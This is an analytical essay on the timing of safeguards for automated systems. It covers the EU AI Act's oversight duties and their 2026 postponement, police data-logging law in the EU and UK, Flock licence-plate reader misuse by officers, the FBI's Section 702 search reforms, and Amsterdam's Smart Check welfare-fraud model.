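The Act also requires operators to suspend a system if they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. They must inform the provider and the regulator without undue delay. A rule like this would have made it much harder for Australia's employment department to justify cancelling payments for nearly ten months after a legal warning.

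### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the operator from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" should rule out a second signature from someone who has only read the first person's confirmation. But both people may rely on the same picture, which weakens the second check.

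The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A practical reason for this exception is that a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. A police force can't exempt itself, but its government can exempt every force in the country, even though a wrong match is especially dangerous when the people using it can arrest or deport someone. A narrower exception, for cases in which no second person can respond in time, would have covered the border post.

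European Commission text on operators' duties adds rules for searching recorded images. When police use a system to search these images for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They don't need approval to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception probably covers one of the most common uses, identifying an unknown thief in a shop's camera footage. In all cases, police must record each use in the case file and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone.

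### The 2026 postponement

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. AI in regulated products got an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

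The Act's bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025 and cover old systems as well as new ones. But the amendment weakened another duty already in force. Providers and operators previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. Until December 2027, an operator with poorly trained reviewers therefore faces less legal risk under the Act than it did before.

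### Systems already on the market

Systems that reach the market before the new dates get different treatment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording side by side. The main rules are now:

| System | New designs must comply from | Designs already on the market by then |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III use, private operators | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
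| Annex III use, intended for public authorities | 2 December 2027 | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly, or 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |

AI components of the EU's own large databases have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. *Annex X* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists these databases, beginning with the Schengen Information System, which border guards and police use to look up wanted and missing people.

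The exemption applies to a whole design, so a vendor that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. For example, a company that installs a face-matching system in one shopping centre in November 2027 could sell identical systems to a hundred others in 2029.

For some systems, the postponement is much longer than the sixteen months between the old and new dates. If a benefit office first used a newly designed system on 1 September 2026 to help decide whose payments to reduce, the original timetable would have applied the Act's requirements from the first day. Under the new timetable, the office has until August 2030, 47 months later. A new hiring tool that a private employer introduced on the same day may never have to comply.

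#### When a change ends the exemption

An exempt system comes under the rules if its design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls this a substantial modification. The Act defines that term as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

Raising an alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would probably not count, especially if the designers made the threshold adjustable. Replacing software that counts people with software that recognises them almost certainly would. Retraining the same model on new photographs is harder to classify, partly because an old system may never have had the kind of assessment the definition refers to.

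This rule may discourage vendors from improving old systems. Rebuilding a system's log, or making the system hold alerts for a second reviewer, could end its exemption and bring in every other requirement, so the vendor may decide to leave the system alone. Lawmakers could have avoided this by stating that a change made only to add oversight doesn't end the exemption.

### Was the postponement justified?

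The main argument for delay is that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means, and may have to rebuild its system if the standard later sets different requirements. The European Parliament and Council also noted that member states had been slow to set up authorities to supervise the rules, and concluded that keeping the August date risked increasing costs significantly.

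The European edition of the main standard for AI logs, for example, is due in June 2027, ten months after the original deadline and only six months before the new one. If it is delayed again, companies could reach the new deadline in December 2027 still without the standard.

The objection to the delay is that it rewards companies that launch early. A vendor that spends 2027 building in better oversight and finishes in January 2028 has to meet every requirement, while a competitor that launches a cruder product in November 2027 can keep selling it to private customers under the exemption for as long as it keeps the design. The exemption was in the original Act, but the amendment gave companies sixteen more months to qualify for it.

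There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because a company that obeyed the law when it designed its product could otherwise face a large bill for rebuilding it. But that doesn't explain why the exemption should cover systems designed after the EU passed the Act in 2024, since their makers knew the requirements were coming.

The shortage of standards also justifies postponing some duties more than others. Measuring whether oversight is effective is difficult, and companies may need guidance on it, but they don't need an international standard to record who confirmed a match or to install a working stop button. The EU could have kept the original date for basic logs and stop functions, even rough ones, and postponed the rest. Instead it postponed all the duties together, so people may later be unable to reconstruct decisions made during the extra sixteen months.

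In the meantime, operators have other legal duties, including under data protection law. Public authorities can ask for the Act's safeguards in their contracts now, which would be sensible for any system they expect to be using in 2030.

### Older police databases

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016) governs how police and other criminal justice authorities handle personal data, whether or not they use AI. Their automated systems must log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. When someone consults or discloses data, the log must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. The authority must show the logs to the data protection regulator on request.

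This rule is more useful than the AI Act's for a case like officer 22's, because it applies to searches that produce no match. A police force in the EU that uses facial recognition will eventually have to follow both laws.

National laws had to apply from 6 May 2018, but the directive allowed more time for old systems:

- A country could give systems set up before 6 May 2016 until 6 May 2023, if changing them sooner would have taken disproportionate effort.
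- If that would still have caused serious difficulties for a particular system, the country could extend the deadline to 6 May 2026 at the latest. It had to explain the difficulties to the European Commission.

The oldest databases could therefore operate without the required logs for up to ten years after the directive's adoption, and misuse during that time may be impossible to trace. But the directive handled the transition better than the AI Act in two ways. Its cut-off came days after its adoption, so nobody could escape the rules by launching a system quickly, whereas the AI Act's cut-off for Annex III systems is still a year away. The directive also set a final deadline for every old system, even if its owner never changed the design.

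#### Britain drops the reason

The UK copied the logging rule into its own law before it left the EU, then removed part of it. Forbes Solicitors' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that section 82 of the Act ended the requirement for law enforcement agencies to record why they consulted or disclosed data. Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025* dates the change to 20 August 2025, and the regulator, the ICO, confirms it in *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025). Police systems must still log who looked at which data and when.

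The change took effect about eight months before the directive's last deadline for old systems. Another risk of a long transition period, therefore, is that lawmakers will repeal a duty before the oldest systems have to meet it.

The government argued that this would save time. Police Professional's *New Bill will harness ‘power of data’ to cut bureaucracy* reports that the government expected to free up to 1.5 million hours of police time and save about £42.8 million a year. Officers who misuse a database can also type a false reason, so their entries are weak evidence.

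The civil liberties group Statewatch opposed the same change in an earlier bill, in *UK law changes will make it harder to hold police to account*. Open Rights Group's *Police to get more data powers despite Sarah Everard records breach* illustrates what is at stake with the case of Everard, whom a serving officer murdered in 2021. The Metropolitan Police initially identified 104 officers and staff who might have opened files about her without a proper policing purpose, and more than two thirds of the cases required action.

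In a case as well known as that one, investigators could do without a logged reason, because they could compare the names in the log with the list of people working on the case. The reason matters more when an officer looks up an ordinary number plate. If he doesn't record one, an auditor has to ask him months later, when he can say he has forgotten or choose an excuse that fits what the auditor already knows. A reason entered at the time commits him to one explanation, which other records may contradict.

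Britain could also have made the entry quicker instead of abolishing it. If typing a reason takes thirty seconds and entering a case number takes five, switching to case numbers would save five sixths of the time. Case numbers would also give auditors something to check. Police forces can still choose to require them, and the planned British law on facial recognition could restore the duty for facial recognition searches.

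### Suspended delivery riders

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, protects people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. They can lose income immediately if their account is suspended. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

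This is stricter than the AI Act's general oversight rule in Article 14, which would let software suspend a rider automatically as long as an overseer could reverse the suspension. Under the directive, the rider keeps the account until a person decides otherwise. A platform could still formally comply by having someone approve hundreds of suspensions an hour, so the directive also requires platforms to employ enough competent people with authority to override automated decisions. It protects those people from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which would help the reviewer whose manager counts rejections against him.

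Member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws, and the directive sets no later date for software that platforms were already using, so launching early doesn't exempt them. A directive binds member states, so a rider generally can't rely on it against a private company until national law puts it into effect. In a country that missed the deadline, software may go on suspending riders without a human decision unless some other law forbids it.

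## Evidence from systems that added safeguards early or late

No US federal law governs number plate cameras, so Flock, the best-known company selling them to American police, has largely decided for itself when to add safeguards. It logged every search from the beginning but added most other protections only after officers had misused the system. The FBI also acted late, tightening its rules for a database it had searched for more than a decade. Amsterdam, by contrast, tried to make its model for detecting welfare fraud fair before using it on live applications.

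### A log that few people read

Flock installed its first camera in 2017 and now has more than 120,000, which record about 20 billion plate scans a month. Without a warrant, an officer can type in a plate and see where the cameras have photographed that car. The company has always kept a record of each search, but Security Systems News' *Flock Safety introduces Audit Assistance tool for accountable public safety technology* describes the traditional way of auditing those records as "manual, tedious, and reactive". Supervisors had to choose to check the records to see what an officer had searched for.

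The reasons officers entered for their searches were often useless to anyone who reviewed them. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over license plate cameras. It covers 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, where three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", made up nearly a third of the stated reasons. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, a Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

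That investigation also describes Marci Bakely, whose former boyfriend was a police chief near Atlanta. He looked up her license plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. She learned how many searches he had made from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public records laws. When she asked for a restraining order, a judge refused because she couldn't prove that the stalking was continuing. The log could have helped her, but she didn't feel safe requesting it from the police department he ran. State investigators arrested him three months later, and he died before trial.

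### Safeguards added one at a time

Flock's main changes came in this order:

| Date | Change | Did police agencies have to use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A log of every search | Yes |
| July 2025 | A case number for each search | No |
| December 2025 | No officer names or plates in logs shared between agencies | Yes |
| April 2026 | Software that looks for unusual searches | No |
| August 2026 | Announcement that case numbers, the detection software and automatic lockouts will be compulsory | By the end of 2026 |

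Flock's December 2025 change weakened oversight. When an officer searches another city's cameras, that city's network log records the search. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), by the founder of Have I Been Flocked, quotes a company email announcing that these logs would no longer contain the officer's name, the plate or the reason for the search. Six months earlier, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, had written that each search and its reason were "preserved permanently in the audit trail" of every agency whose cameras the officer had searched.

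Flock said it wanted to protect officers and active investigations. It had reason for concern, because several police departments had released logs without removing the license plates, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. The website Have I Been Flocked had made more than 2.3 million of those plates searchable, including those of people under investigation. But citizens had also used the site to expose officers. Van Pelt's *Sunlight for the Surveillers* reports that readers of the published logs found suspected stalking in Joplin that police had missed in fourteen months of oversight.

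Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code that stayed the same across searches. A reader could still have noticed 600 searches for one car without knowing whose it was. This would not have been perfectly private, because someone who knew when the police had searched for a particular car might work out its code, but it would have preserved much more of the log's value.

Publishing logs can also make the entries less informative. A police intelligence centre in the Houston area advised officers to "be as vague as permissible" about their reasons because the public might read them, according to 404 Media's *Police Told to Be As Vague as Permissible*. Recording a case number partly avoids this problem, since it means little to an outsider but lets an auditor find the file.

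#### Detection, then compulsion

Audit Assistance, which Flock released in April 2026, looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and alerts an administrator in the officer's own agency. In Georgia, dozens of misuse cases led to arrests, resignations and suspensions, many of them after audits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Savannah's police department fired six employees after the software flagged possible misuse, and that DeKalb County suspended eight after an audit.

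Early in August the Post reported that authorities had accused or charged at least 50 officers across the country with misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. About a week later, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced that every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance and enter case codes by the end of the year. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. If a user's searches look abnormal enough, the software will suspend the account until an administrator reviews it.

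Langley also cut the default period for keeping plate records from 30 days to seven. Existing customers keep their current period, so the shorter default mainly protects people in places that sign up later.

The alerts and lockouts still depend on the agency's administrator. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reports that this person is the police chief in some towns, and that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over their own searches. A Milwaukee detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock also faced misconduct charges himself. A compulsory alert is much less useful if it goes to the person it concerns, which is a practical reason to send a copy to an auditor outside the force.

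### How the misuse came to light

According to Carscoops, by May 2026 the Institute for Justice had found at least 14 cases in which officers used license plate readers to track partners, former partners or people they wanted to date, and most surfaced because the victims noticed something odd. By September it had found dozens. The institute's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* concludes that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of these cases, and that most came to light after victims went to the police, usually to report stalking more generally.

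The individual entries suggest that this has begun to change since Audit Assistance appeared. In the tally, 39 of the stalking cases date from May 2026 or later. Four of those entries credit an audit, four credit a journalist's enquiries, and a few mention a complaint by the victim. Three more concern Savannah, where the department told the Associated Press that Flock's audit function had alerted it (Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Among earlier entries that give an origin, complaints from victims outnumber audits.

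This is weak evidence of a change, since most entries give no origin. The dates are also inconsistent. Some refer to when the searches began and others to when the officer faced charges, so a case found by an audit in 2026 can be dated 2024. The Post's investigation also probably prompted reporters and police chiefs to check logs they would otherwise have ignored.

The Institute's wider list, which also covers wrongful stops and improper data sharing, had more than 140 incidents on 12 August (Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026)). It reached 197 in early September and has since grown to 279. More people were looking for misuse, and much of what they found was old, so misuse itself is very unlikely to have doubled in that time.

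Some of the cases involved hundreds or thousands of searches. In Lufkin, Texas, prosecutors obtained 100 felony counts against an officer who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew. In Pinellas County, Florida, reporters found a deputy's roughly 300 searches for one woman in the department's own audit data. A supervisor could probably have caught both cases without artificial intelligence by reading a weekly list of the plates each officer had searched for most often.

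### How much misuse the software misses

Flock Safety regards the arrests as proof that its safeguards work. Its *What Happens If Law Enforcement Misuses the Flock System* argues that bad officers would behave badly without the technology too and would be less likely to get caught. The technology does make stalking more traceable, since an officer who follows his former wife in his own car leaves no log. But it also makes stalking easier, because he can follow her to hundreds of places from his desk.

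The American Civil Liberties Union objects that nobody independent has evaluated the software. ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* argues that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, the public can't tell whether Flock catches 95% of them or 5%. If audits expose 100 officers, a 95% catch rate would mean that about 105 of Flock's 140,000 active users are misusing it, while a 5% rate would mean that 2,000 are, with 1,900 of them still undetected. Until somebody measures the catch rate, the known cases are weak evidence of the total, even if they are "an infinitesimally small number", as an investor in Flock told the Post.

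Christopher Ingraham, who works on the Institute's database, believes that Flock introduced the tool in Georgia first, which would explain why so many departments there caught several officers at once (The Daily Signal's *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*). If he is right, and Georgia's officers are no worse than others, departments elsewhere probably had similar numbers of undetected cases. However, Ingraham inferred the order of the roll-out from the data, and Georgia has a specific law against misusing plate readers, which makes arrests easier there.

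An evaluator could measure the catch rate more directly with existing logs. Victims and reporters exposed many officers without the software's help, so running it over those officers' old searches would show how many of them it flags. The result would probably overstate the catch rate, because officers who make thousands of searches are easier for both people and software to detect. The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance* describes an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, accused of only five unauthorised searches. According to a police affidavit, he was checking whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. Five searches labelled as welfare checks might not be unusual enough for any software to flag, though they could do as much harm as many of the larger cases.

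Flock keeps the detection criteria secret so that officers can't learn to avoid them. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the criteria, but an independent evaluator could still test the software under a confidentiality agreement.

Requiring case numbers could help in a case like Menasha's, since the officer would have had to invent one or attach the search to someone else's file. The ACLU doubts this safeguard too. When Flock's system began blocking searches with forbidden purposes in 2025, officers found that it accepted "investigation", or even "hehehe", as a reason. A case number will be harder to fake only if the software checks it against the case file.

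### Why Flock waited

Langley told the Post that he had expected local lawmakers to make the optional safeguards compulsory, but that they had not. A year earlier, however, he had told Forbes, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case number requirement but saw no reason why Flock had not designed the system that way from the start.

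The misuse was foreseeable, so Collingridge's dilemma doesn't explain the delay. A decade ago the Associated Press found hundreds of cases in which officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours and journalists in older police databases. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with policing experience could have expected private searches to be a problem.

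The main obstacle to this retrofit seems to have been fear of putting off customers, not engineering. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina, told the Post that companies like Flock "don't want any impediments to police adoption". The technical side was probably cheap. The case number field had existed for 13 months and the detection software for about four when Flock made them compulsory. Flock also runs the software centrally, so it can change the rules for thousands of agencies without visiting their cameras.

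Optional safeguards also tend to stay off where people need them most. More than a third of Flock's customers had turned on Audit Assistance by August, but a police chief who was stalking someone had strong reason to leave it off, and a department that had never read its logs was unlikely to opt in to alerts about them.

By August the commercial pressure had reversed and now favoured safeguards. More than 50 agencies or local governments had cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras since January, according to a campaign group's count that Rankin and Lauer cite. Because customers could leave, they did more to speed up the safeguards than the victims had.

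### The FBI's searches about Americans

The FBI's case concerns a database rather than an AI system, but unlike Flock's, it has several years of figures from after the change. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the collection contains Americans' messages, and FBI staff can search it for a particular American's name or email address.

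Starting in 2021, the FBI changed its software and rules. The search tool had included Section 702 data by default, so staff sometimes searched that data unintentionally. The new version required them to opt in. Staff also had to write a case-specific justification before reading messages returned by a search about an American, and get a lawyer's approval before running large batches of searches.

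The official totals in *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* then fell steeply:

| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The 2021 total of about 3 million is a poor baseline because around 1.9 million of those searches looked for possible victims of foreign hackers who were targeting American infrastructure. The bureau also now counts repeated searches for the same term only once, so comparing an old figure with a new one exaggerates the fall. Under the old method, the 2022 figure would be about 204,000 instead of 119,383.

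The steepest fall in the table came after Congress passed a law in April 2024. The law wrote many of the FBI's own reforms into statute and largely ended searches meant only to find evidence of an ordinary crime. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates American intelligence, attributes the low numbers largely to technical and policy controls and to "individual caution" among staff. The effects of the software, the law and the caution are impossible to separate.

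The number of searches can fall without a fall in improper searches. Cautious staff may have skipped some searches that would have helped them warn the victim of a hacking attack. To judge the reforms, an auditor would need to compare the share of searches that broke the rules in random samples from before and after the reforms.

Still, changing a default seems an unusually effective retrofit, because it affects everyone who never thinks about the setting. A bad default affects just as many people. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) describes a Californian city where 29 of 30 Flock cameras had been set to give agencies across the state access since they were installed. More than 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year before the police chief shut the cameras down.

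The FBI also had a deadline, because Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2024 law renewed it for only two years. Officials who wanted to keep the database had to persuade sceptical legislators that they had brought the searches under control. Such an expiry date can offset an operator's growing dependence on a system, because the operator must seek permission again and critics have a set time to demand changes.

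### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam aimed to build a fair system from the start. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged some for closer review. A flag did not lead to automatic rejection, but an investigator could then ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what the city did to prevent unfairness. The city chose a model whose workings people can inspect. It left out gender, ethnic background and other protected characteristics, and used 15 other pieces of information. It also gave journalists its code and documents while it was still developing the model. By contrast, Rotterdam had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for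 bias.

#### Four ways to measure unfairness

The city's first tests showed that leaving out nationality had not made the model neutral. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
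| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse by the last. This happens because the share of applicants with something worth investigating differs between the two groups in the data. The figures imply that it was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. When such rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The rates may be biased, since they rest on the judgements of caseworkers, who may have treated the groups differently.

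The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western applicants who deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had done nothing wrong, and less weight to the other cases. The original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants as Western ones. After reweighting, the gap nearly disappeared.

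The city's reweighting made the model fairer by nationality but less fair to full-time parents. They had already been more likely than others to be flagged when there was nothing to investigate, and the reweighting increased the difference.

#### The pilot

Until then, the city had tested the model on old applications, so nobody had suffered consequences. From June to August 2023, it used the model on all new applications. During this period, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, the reverse of the original bias.

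The model also failed at its main task. The city had wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. Instead, the number of investigations rose, and they were barely more likely to find one. This was partly because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients, so a threshold chosen on the training data was too low in practice. The city could have raised the threshold, but it had no equally simple remedy for the bias. In late November 2023, it announced that it was shelving the project.

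Lighthouse Reports could not check every figure itself, because privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Instead, the city ran the journalists' tests and returned totals. It could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the overall pattern agrees with its internal reports.

#### Failure or success?

The city spent years on Smart Check, but it failed as an attempt to build a fair fraud detector. The early correction for bias did not hold for new applicants in a three-month pilot. This supports the case for waiting, because the designers had fitted their safeguard to old data and could not have known how it would behave in use. However, the pilot covered a limited number of people, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

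The Smart Check trial mostly succeeded in avoiding harm from a bad fraud detector. The city decided what to measure before it began, collected the figures, and stopped when they were poor. Michigan's unemployment agency, by contrast, made about 20,000 wrongful fraud findings before the state corrected them. The applicants whom Smart Check wrongly sent for investigation during the three-month trial were still harmed, but there were far fewer of them than in Michigan.

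Stopping was also easier for Amsterdam than it would have been later, because the model was not yet a permanent part of the welfare office and the city could return to its caseworkers.

The pilot was an early safeguard, but it did not include a plan for a fair comparison between the model and caseworkers. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. The old process had its own biases, including a tendency to wrongly investigate women more often than men. The city could have learned which was fairer by randomly assigning each new application to the model or a caseworker.

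The city paid for evidence about this model while giving it up was still cheap. Opponents of such systems might say that the city could have saved its money by never starting. It could not have known that in advance, although the poor record of similar models elsewhere was a warning.

### What the cases show about timing

These cases can't show that early safeguards work better than late ones. Flock serves thousands of police agencies, the FBI searched a single intelligence collection, and Amsterdam tested one model for three months. They differ in so many ways that the timing of the safeguards could explain all of the difference in results or none of it. The sample is also skewed, because journalists write about stalking by police officers and ambitious projects that collapse, but give little attention to systems with good safeguards that work.

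Comparisons within each case are more useful. Flock's history shows that misuse can be detected later if the searches were logged at the time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Georgia investigators charged a former officer in 2026 over searches from 2024 and 2025. Software released in April 2026 can examine searches from years before. But a case number requirement that starts in December can't supply reasons that officers never gave, so of the safeguards Flock postponed, this is the one whose delay did permanent damage.

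The FBI's figures suggest that safeguards added late can still matter. The bureau's searches fell by about 90% in one year, on a system that had been running since 2008. But the FBI controlled the software and employed everyone who used it, and Congress could let its authority lapse. An operator with none of these conditions would probably see a smaller effect. The improvement also did not help Americans whose messages the FBI had improperly searched before 2021.

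Amsterdam's experience suggests that a safeguard is not reliable just because designers included it early. The system's designers built in both the reweighting, which failed, and the measurements that revealed the failure.

Flock's staggered rollout of its detection software could provide better evidence. Some agencies adopted the software voluntarily in the spring, and Flock requires the rest to adopt it by the end of December. An outside team could randomly sample searches from both groups, before and after each adopted the software, and check them against case files. The early adopters were probably better run already, so the team would need to compare how misuse changed in each group, not just which group had less. The comparison would be stronger if Flock had randomly chosen which of the remaining agencies got the software first. Flock could do this with its next safeguard at almost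 no cost.
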